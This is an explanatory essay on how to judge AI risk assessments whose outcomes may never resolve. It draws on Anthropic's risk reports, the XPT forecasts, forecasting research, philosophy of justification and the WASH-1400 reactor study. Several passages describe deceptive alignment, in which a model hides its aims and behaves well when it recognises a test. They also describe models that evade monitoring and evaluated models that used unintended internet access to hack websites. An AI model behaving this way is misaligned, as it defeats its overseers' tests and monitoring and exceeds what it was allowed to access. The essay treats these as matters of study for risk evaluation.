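# How to judge an AI risk assessment when the truth is not known

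## What an AI risk assessment claims and why its truth may stay unknown

An AI risk assessment is an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a particular harm, with the reasoning and evidence behind it. The likelihood may be a number or a word such as "low", and the harm may come from one model or from AI in general. Developers assess the models they build and use, while forecasters and academics assess the risks from AI over decades. People who rely on an assessment usually have to act before anyone learns whether it was right, and in some cases nobody will ever learn.

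For example, in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low". Misalignment means, roughly, that a model has aims or habits its developers would reject. In February, Anthropic had called the risk "very low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

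The other example is a set of forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters (people chosen for unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity, revised their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons. According to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median forecast of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

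| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT came out. At least one estimate from inside the industry is now far higher. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) gives the period as the next decade.

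Ground truth is the actual answer to a question, which someone could check a forecast or test result against. A question resolves when its answer becomes known well enough to score the forecasts made on it. Some questions have a ground truth but never resolve. For example, a model either is or isn't hiding something from its developers today, but there may be no way to find out which. When many questions do resolve, one can also check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability will happen.

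### Why a claim may not resolve

The simplest obstacle is that some forecasts cover long periods. Nobody can answer "no" to a question about extinction by 2100 until 2100, and Hadshar says it will take "many decades" to find out which XPT forecasts were more accurate. By then, most of the forecasters and most of the people who might have used their numbers will be dead.

Rarity is a separate problem, and waiting does little to solve it. The 2030 forecasts in the table will resolve soon but will provide almost no evidence about which group is right. The experts' median for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters' median, but the two groups put the probability of survival at 99.98% and 99.9999%. If someone starts out thinking either group is equally likely to have the right figure, and 2030 passes without extinction, then by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability given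 new evidence) their probability that the superforecasters are right rises from 50% to 50.005%. Survival to 2100 would raise it to about 50.7%. A developer's clean record is weak evidence for the same reason. If every new model carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, which most people would find alarming, a developer would still have an even chance of releasing 69 models without one.

Extinction forecasts are harder still to judge, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. The XPT's definition allows for a few thousand survivors, but they would be unlikely to score forecasts. The record can therefore only ever show that extinction did not happen. Hubinger can never be shown to be right, and survival would not refute the estimate either, since a person who says 10% expects survival nine times in ten. In any record of extinction forecasts, the lowest numbers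 will have scored best, however great the danger really was.

Some of the facts that a risk assessment makes claims about already exist but are hidden. The main example is deceptive alignment, in which a model has aims its developers would reject and behaves well to hide them. Such a model behaves well in a test because it recognises the test or is waiting for a better opportunity, and its transcript may be identical to that of an honest model, which behaves well because it aims to. How much a clean result lowers the probability of deception therefore depends on how likely a deceptive model was to give itself away in the test.

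Anthropic's definition of misalignment includes cases that may not be observable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the August edition's statement that misaligned computation "need not be observable". Scheming inside a single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one small piece of text) would count even if the output looked harmless. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its argument that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Catching a model scheming would show that it is misaligned, but no amount of good behaviour, by any date, would show that it isn't, which is the reverse of the situation with extinction. Even facts that nobody is hiding can go unnoticed for a while. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and hacked real websites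 in three incidents, before a retrospective review discovered it.

A warning may also prompt the action that prevents the harm. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. If no major cyberattack follows such a delay, the worry may have been groundless, or it may have been sound and the delay may have worked. The absence of an attack does not show which. Testers can still check part of the assessment by measuring what the model can do in a simulated network, but they cannot check what a prompt release would have led to.

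Some assessments consist entirely of claims about what would happen in other circumstances. In the February 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, Anthropic set out to describe two levels of risk. The "marginal" level is the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, so it compares the real world with one without Anthropic's systems. The "absolute" level is the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. No one will ever be able to observe either of these imagined worlds. The harm itself also depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. For example, Anthropic worries that a model might take an action that raises the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by half or more. If a model did that and the catastrophe never came, the harm might leave no trace.

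Conditional forecasts have a milder version of the problem. After the XPT, organisers asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (here, AI cheap and capable enough to fully replace human labour) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1%, compared with 0.225% without the assumption; the experts gave 6%, compared with 2%. If no such AI arrives by 2070, nobody can score the conditional forecasts.

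Several of these obstacles can apply to one claim. Anthropic's "low" rating concerns a rare event that depends on a hidden fact about its models and that the company is trying to prevent. Other claims in the same document are easier to assess. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by the automation of research, as an early warning threshold, and an outsider with enough data can estimate that pace. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

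### Four things "a good assessment" can mean

Someone who praises an assessment may mean that it is true, as when a developer says that a model is not deceptive and it is not. A probability such as 3% is never plainly true or false after a single outcome, so the nearest equivalent is how close it came to that outcome. They may mean that the assessment is one of a long run of forecasts that is well calibrated as a whole. They may mean that the conclusion follows from the evidence available when the author wrote. Or they may mean that the assessment is useful because it helps someone choose better between their options.

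A risk assessment can be true, supported by evidence, well calibrated or useful without being all four. In an invented case, 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive. A test catches 90 of them and never flags an honest model, so 910 models pass, 10 of them deceptive. If an assessor knows these figures and gives each model that passes a 1.1% chance of being deceptive, the estimates are well calibrated and supported by the evidence. But anyone who takes 1.1% to mean that a model is fine will be wrong about ten of them. A second assessor ignores the test, which is the best evidence available, and gives every model 10%. This is also perfectly calibrated, since 100 in 1,000 are deceptive, but it doesn't help the developer decide which models to release. A third assessor has a hunch that a particular model is deceptive even though it passed, and happens to be right, so the claim is true but unsupported.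 If the developer's rule is to release any model with less than a 5% chance of deception, a careless estimate of 3% for the models that passed would be as useful as 1.1%, because both lead to the same decision.

METR agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

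In February, Anthropic also rated the risk that a model might help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, calling it "very low but not negligible". Its listed safeguards included classifiers, programs that block dangerous answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The August report revised the February rating to "low". A careful reader who had only the published argument in February could have found it well supported. New facts about the safeguards were enough to change the rating, without an attack having happened.

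A risk assessment can be useful even when people disagree widely about the truth. XPT superforecasters and experts differed by a factor of about eight on extinction by 2100. But when Hadshar's colleagues asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. For those two choices, it did not matter which group was right. It mattered a little more for a third question, how to divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything, because the superforecasters, asked after the tournament, put nuclear risk first.

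### Why a bare "low" cannot be scored

Anthropic has published a series of verbal ratings of much the same danger. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic rated it "very low but not negligible". The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, rated it "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the same label now covered a higher risk. In August Anthropic stopped using "very low", although it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" that rating. Mowshowitz, who would lean towards "medium", remarks that there seems to be no strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium". Without one, it is hard to tell whether Mowshowitz and Anthropic disagree about the danger or only about what the words mean.

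Even once the outcome is known, a risk assessment that says only "low" can't be scored. If there is a catastrophe, the company can fairly reply that low is not zero. If there is none, "low" looks sensible, but "very low" or "medium" would have too. A score measures the gap between a stated probability and what happened, and "low" doesn't state a probability. One reader may take it to mean 0.01% and another 5%, which would earn very different scores if the catastrophe occurred.

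Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. The August argument splits risk into the probability that a type of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. Anthropic rates one type "very unlikely" to exist and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it does. If that means a 1% probability and safeguards that miss 20% of the harm, multiplying the two gives 0.2%. If it means 5% and 45%, which is also a reasonable reading, the result is 2.25%, about eleven times as much.

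The XPT question avoids most of this because it names an event (fewer than 5,000 people left), a cause and a date. A verbal rating could do the same. If "low" meant a chance between 0.1% and 1% a year, one would expect between one and ten events across a thousand model-years rated "low", and someone could count them. Even a loose number helps. Hubinger's "more than 10%" allows anything up to certainty, but it still clearly contradicts both XPT medians, which no adjective could do. Ratings without numbers still have an order, so something would be wrong with the scale if harm followed "very low" ratings more often than "low" ones. But that check needs many ratings and a fair number of harms, and we hope never to have the catastrophes it would require.

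Developers can have an honest reason to describe a risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic says that the probabilities of the risks from automated research are difficult to assess and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. A single figure would hide that disagreement, but so does the word "low". Publishing the spread of individual estimates would show it.

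## Can an assessment be judged by its method alone?

Many claims about AI risk will not be settled in time to help anyone, so for now people can judge them only by the evidence and reasoning behind them. Some would say this is enough, because the reasoning is the only thing worth judging. Others reply that nobody can tell good reasoning from bad without checking, at some point, whether it leads to true answers.

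### The case for judging the reasoning

The argument for judging the method alone is that assessors choose which evidence to gather, how to weigh it and what to conclude, but don't control how events turn out, which depends partly on luck. Suppose two developers look at the same evidence, reason in the same way and each put the risk from a new model at 1%. If one of the models then causes a disaster, that developer's assessment was still no worse than the other's. On this view, the quality of an assessment must lie in its reasoning, which is complete when the assessment comes out, so a competent reader can judge it then.

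Decision analysts make the same distinction between a good decision and a good outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether other people respect it. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions, including one about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead. The odds were the same in both versions of the case, but on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the man lived and −0.05 when they read that he died. In the experiments where Baron and Hershey asked, participants agreed that they should ignore the outcome, but it affected their ratings anyway.

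A disaster doesn't make the earlier reasoning worse, but people may still need to look at outcomes to recognise good reasoning. Similarly, engineers crash cars to find out how safe they are, even though a car's safety depends on its design and is there before anyone drives it.

Baron and Hershey allow that outcomes can be fair evidence. If the decision maker knew things that the judge doesn't, a bad result is a reason to suspect that the hidden information pointed to danger. This applies to AI developers, who know more about their models and safeguards than they publish. Outcomes also help when someone makes a run of similar decisions, just as you can learn about the cards left in an unfamiliar deck by drawing some of them.

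The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) cites a rule poker players use: the right play is the one most likely to win, even if it wins only 51% of the time, and losing the hand doesn't make it wrong. The rule deserves trust because players who follow it do better over many hands. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Defining Decision Quality* likewise defends good decisions on the ground that they lead to better outcomes on average. So even people who warn against judging a decision by its result appeal to results in the long run, and that run may have to be very long. A 51% win rate over 10,000 even-money hands is only two standard errors above 50%, which is about the usual threshold for ruling out luck, and there will never be that many AI catastrophes and near misses to count.

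### Holding people to account for their method

Intelligence agencies have a similar problem. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) says that governments ask analysts to predict events that may be inherently unpredictable, then blame them for both false alarms and missed warnings. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses the choice between holding analysts accountable for how they reached a conclusion and for whether it was accurate. Analysts judged only on process can always say that they followed best practice, while those judged only on accuracy may be blamed for bad luck.

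In 2014 and 2015 researchers compared the two arrangements in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The experiment ran for ten months and had 1,850 participants and up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The forecasters in the main comparison all took the same training in good practice. The researchers then scored some of them only on accuracy, some only on process and some on an equal mix. Half of the process score came from habits such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of the written reasons.

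The researchers measured accuracy by squared error, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the accuracy group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. But the process group wrote more persuasive reasons. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing them, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group's reasons. About 85% of all such changes were improvements, but readers who changed their forecasts gained no more accuracy from the process group's reasons than from the other groups'.

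This is some evidence that people who answer for their reasoning get better at convincing others without getting better at being right. That matters for AI developers, whose safety reports are mostly written argument. But the differences between individual forecasters were small, and a better process score might have closed the gap. The accuracy group also got new scores about three times a month as its questions resolved, which no forecaster of extinction will get. And the process score itself depended on outcomes, because the researchers had picked those habits after finding that forecasters who had them in the previous three years were more accurate.

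### Why a method needs a record

A method can be careful, consistent and open to inspection and still be worthless. An astrologer might follow the rules of astrology for every horoscope, publish the working and have a colleague check it. Astronomers are careful too, but we trust their eclipse predictions because the eclipses happen when predicted.

The philosophical version of this idea is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman describe it as the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Eyesight and memory count as such processes, but not wishful thinking or guesswork.

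Risk assessments usually give probabilities, so reliabilists need a measure of success other than truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes proposals to use calibration. Goldman pointed out that someone who is right in about 70% of their opinions could become perfectly calibrated by giving each one a probability of 70%, with no good reason for most of those numbers. The assessor who gave all 1,000 models a 10% chance of being deceptive was calibrated in the same uninformative way. Another philosopher, Tang, therefore asks that a probability match how often claims with the same grounds are true. In that invented case, 10 of the 910 models that passed the test were deceptive, so an estimate of 1.1% for a model that passed meets Tang's requirement and 10% doesn't.

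Internalists disagree with reliabilism because they think justification depends on the evidence a person has. They ask us to imagine people who have the same experiences as we do, but whose perceptions all come from a deceiving demon. Their senses are unreliable, so simple reliabilism implies that their beliefs about the world are unjustified. But they reason from the same experiences just as well as we do, so it seems unfair to say that we are justified and they aren't.

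Something similar could happen to people who test AI models. In one possible world, nearly all the models that pass a test are honest, and in another, nearly all of them are deceptive and skilled at hiding it. Evaluators in both worlds read the same clean transcripts and have the same reasons for their conclusions. The internalist is right that neither group deserves more blame. Some reliabilists accept this and call the demon's victims blameless but not justified. But a developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know which world it is in, and it can't learn that from the evaluators' good conduct.

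Reliability also doesn't help if nobody knows about it. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has any such power. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York, and BonJour thought this belief was unjustified. If someone had equally reliable hunches about which models were deceptive, but no one had checked them, a developer would be foolish to act on them. Several philosophers, including Goldman, have come to require both that evidence supports a belief and that a reliable process produced it.

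Evidence of reliability must also come from outside the method. The philosopher Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and counts this as a success for the gauge. After enough readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank in any other way. A developer that counted every clean result from a deception test as a correct result would make the same mistake. After 100 clean results the test would have a perfect record, but the developer would know no more than before about whether it worked.

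### What counts as the same method

One compromise is to require that a method has a record of correct answers, without requiring that each new claim made with it be checked against the truth. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth in 2100 without waiting until 2100, because they have used the same theory of gravity and kind of calculation to correctly predict the positions of many other bodies. If the compromise works, a forecaster who earned trust on questions whose answers became known could also be trusted on questions whose answers don't.

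Judging a claim by its method's track record only works if the claim comes from the same method as the earlier ones, and it is hard to tell when it does. In Conee and Feldman's example, Smith sees a maple tree outside his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. The process behind his belief can be described as perception, as vision, or as seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. Each of these processes has its own success rate, and it is unclear which rate should decide whether Smith's belief is justified. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and forecasters and statisticians call it the problem of choosing a reference class.

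The XPT superforecasters' median forecast of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 fits several classes. It comes from people with excellent records, though they earned those records mostly on questions that resolved within a year or so. It is also a forecast about an event up to 78 years away, about technology that nobody had yet built, and about human extinction. The class of extinction forecasts will always favour low numbers, whatever the forecaster's skill. All of these descriptions are accurate, so someone who wants to trust the figure can choose the first class, and someone who doesn't can choose the second or third.

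Philosophers who draw on psychology would exclude from the description of a method every feature that has no causal role. The colour of Smith's socks doesn't affect how he sees, so "seeing while wearing green socks" is not a sensible class. This rule doesn't help much with forecasts, because the length of the forecast and the novelty of the technology plausibly do affect accuracy. Others note that ordinary people tend to agree on a moderately general description such as "vision", but agreement on a label wouldn't show that forecasts about North Korean missiles and forecasts about extinction are equally reliable.

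Narrowing the class makes its cases more like the claim but leaves fewer of them to count. At the extreme, the class contains only the claim itself, so its success rate is either 100% or 0%, and we can't know which until we know whether the claim is true. A class's record can also go out of date. Weather forecasts are better than they were 20 years ago, so an average over the whole period would understate how good they are now. With AI, a past average could instead overstate how good a test is now, because a test that caught deception in older models may miss it in newer ones that are better at recognising tests.

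Research on other catastrophes shows that two assessments can use the same method and reach very different answers. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 estimates across 13 kinds of hazard. Two of the research teams had estimated the chance that experiments with influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes and spreads, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Nearly all the disagreement was about the model's inputs, so nobody could have used the method's track record to decide which estimate to believe.

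Beard and colleagues rated the methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups and usefulness for policy, which they could do without waiting for a catastrophe. They found no single best method, but they did find poor ones. They gave the lowest rating on every criterion except accessibility to the "doomsday argument", which estimates how long humanity will last from our position in the sequence of all humans who will ever live. They also found that researchers often cite badly made estimates when better ones exist. Inspecting a method can therefore reveal faults before any outcome is known, but it is much less able to show that a method with no visible faults gives the right number.

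AI risk may have no suitable class. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* argues that past events cannot provide the probability of the most severe global catastrophes, because none has ever happened. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI is less unusual in this respect than it looks. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and risk managers often have to work with rough and contested expert judgements. This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore AI risk for lack of data. But the shuttle had already flown 24 times, and engineers had seen seal damage on some of those flights. The difference between the two cases may be one of degree, as the paper says, but it is large.

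The compromise therefore works for some parts of an AI risk assessment. Assessors repeatedly make claims about how fast models are improving, what a model can do in a simulated network and how often a safeguard blocks a forbidden request. These claims turn out to be true or false, so the methods behind them can build up a track record. There is no such record for the step from these claims to the probability of a catastrophe, or for the judgement that the assessment has left nothing important out.

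### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Even when there is no record for a particular kind of catastrophe, there is a record of how often scientific arguments turn out to contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this to correct very small risk estimates. They point out that when a safety report gives a probability of catastrophe, the figure is really the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. To get the probability a reader should believe, one has to add the risk that remains if the argument is unsound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

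P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion. It looks very solid, so the reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The first part of the sum is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the argument's own figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

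The correction matters most when the argument's own figure is tiny. The table repeats the calculation for four starting figures, once with the numbers above and once for a much less reliable argument.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Total if a flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance and the risk is then 1 in 1,000 | Total if a flaw has a 1 in 10 chance and the risk is then 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |
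| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 2 in 1,000 |
| 3 in 100 | about 3 in 100 | about 2.8 in 100 |

In the right-hand column, it hardly matters whether the argument puts the risk at one in a billion or one in a million. The bottom figure in that column is lower than the starting figure of 3% because the risk if the argument is flawed is 1%. Similarly, doubts about an argument that AI will almost certainly kill everyone should lower the estimate.

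Ord and colleagues start with retractions to estimate how often arguments are flawed. Researchers found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound. They also cite hospital studies that found dosing errors in 1–2% of drug administrations, although the arithmetic was simple and lives depended on it.

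"Probing the Improbable" divides the errors in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a theory of heat that left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model ignored the contribution of one type of lithium, and the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The chance that an argument is sound is the chance that its theory is adequate, times the chance that its model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculations are correct.

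### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues' main case is the safety of particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. One influential analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the stated risk.

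In 2005, when the RHIC collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports the claim that experts can miss a serious flaw in an important safety argument, but it also shows that such a flaw doesn't have to mean danger, since the corrected upper limit on the risk was lower than the original one.

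The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised a similar worry about black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ (one divided by a 1 followed by 40 zeros). No one could be that sure of having made no mistake. The safety paper Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings gave no number. Its argument was better structured than a single figure because each step covered the case where the previous one was wrong. It argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm. If they kept no charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed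 dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach but didn't think it was enough. They calculated that if society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the total probability of disaster could be no more than about 1.5 in ten million, because the end of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. To stay within that limit, even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume so low a figure without a separate argument for it, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

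The LHC has since run for years without harm. We can't infer from this who was right, because survival was by far the most likely result on either view.

### Objections, and the two missing numbers

A mistake could have made the stated risk too high or too low, but a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, and it can rise by far more. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that when an argument may be wrong, the estimate should move back towards what one would have believed without it. If an election model gives a candidate a one in a billion chance of losing, and the model turns out to have a bug, the sensible estimate moves back towards 50%, where it would have been with no model. A lottery ticket's one in a billion chance doesn't need this correction, because it comes from there being a billion tickets, and a rigged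 draw is no more likely to favour that ticket than any other.

Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers a similar worry about giving weight to tiny probabilities and replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

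The argument also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself, which acknowledges that it could be mistaken. The paper calculates that if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one in a billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

Ord and colleagues do not fully solve the problem of estimating the last two numbers, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) called them "nearly impossible to determine", and added that the LHC safety papers had received far more scrutiny than an ordinary paper. Ord and colleagues themselves say that we have very little idea of the chance of disaster if the argument fails. The chance of a flaw is easier to estimate, because one can count errors in past arguments,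 but choosing which arguments to count brings back the generality problem. Biomedical retractions may be a poor guide to particle physics and a worse one to AI. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which discusses how a court could handle a lawsuit against the LHC, suggests also looking at features of the particular case, such as how mature the theory is and how much room there was for ordinary mistakes.

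The error rate and the risk given a flaw must also use the same definition of "flawed". If the definition includes every slip, flaws are common but most are harmless, so the risk given a flaw should be low. If it includes only errors that overturn the conclusion, flaws are rarer and the risk given one is higher. Combining the high error rate from the broad definition with the high risk from the narrow one exaggerates the danger.

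Despite these problems, the formula is useful for showing how confident readers must be in the reasoning behind a low estimate to accept it. The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the superforecasters' reasoning is unsound, and would in that case adopt the AI experts' median of 0.02%. The reader's estimate should then be about 0.002%, roughly 21 times the superforecasters' figure. For extinction by 2100, the same 10% doubt raises the estimate only from 0.38% to 0.64%. Forecasters can allow for the chance of being wrong before giving a number, and a reader who then adds the full correction would be counting it twice. So it helps if assessors say whether their figure already includes it.

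The best way to make the extra term smaller is to add arguments that don't depend on each other. If each of two safety arguments has a 10% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team argue for safety while another tries to demonstrate a danger. Independence may be hard to get for AI models. A developer might argue that a model is safe because it behaved well in tests and because monitors saw nothing suspicious in its daily work. Both arguments fail if the model can tell when someone is watching. If there is a 5% chance of that, the chance that all the arguments fail is at least 5%, however many of the same kind the developer adds.

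## Did good method predict the truth in fields where the truth arrived?

Past cases can partly show whether critics can recognise a sound assessment from its method. In some fields, including reactor safety and psychology, people criticised studies first and learned later how things turned out. If those critics could tell good work from bad, readers of AI risk assessments have some reason to trust their own criticisms.

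### How the Reactor Safety Study got its numbers

For years, US regulators wanted to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident but had no good way to do it. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes an attempt from the mid-1960s, when a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident at between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion a year. At the lower rate, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first catastrophe. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors at the time, rejected the figures without waiting for an accident. It attributed much of the error to the difficulty of estimating how often a single cause would disable several systems at once.

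The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, was the next attempt and was far more thorough. It began under the same commission and finished under its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Directed by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) and none had melted its fuel, so Rasmussen's team had to calculate the probability of a meltdown instead of estimating it from past meltdowns.

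They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system that could work or fail. Every path ends in either a safe shutdown or an accident. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safety system to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to know their approximate failure rates, even if the whole system has never failed.

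Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, either of two emergency pumps can then cool the core, and each pump fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the chance of a meltdown by this path is one in 10 million a year. Now suppose that one time in 1,000 a single maintenance mistake has disabled both pumps, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The chance of a meltdown rises to about 1.1 in a million a year, eleven times as high, although each pump is almost as reliable as before.

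The team added up the paths and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. They put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at about a factor of five in either direction. They also calculated that accidents at 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite strike was, with a chance of one in a million a year. The team conceded that nobody could prove they had considered every possible accident, but they thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the overall risk much.

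### What the reviewers could tell

After complaints in Congress that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC asked seven experts to review it. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the fault-tree and event-tree method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. But they didn't trust the study's numbers, because the data were often too thin, the treatment of common-cause failures was inadequate and some of the statistics were wrong. They also weren't convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study had concluded. The calculations were so hard to follow that other experts had struggled to check them.

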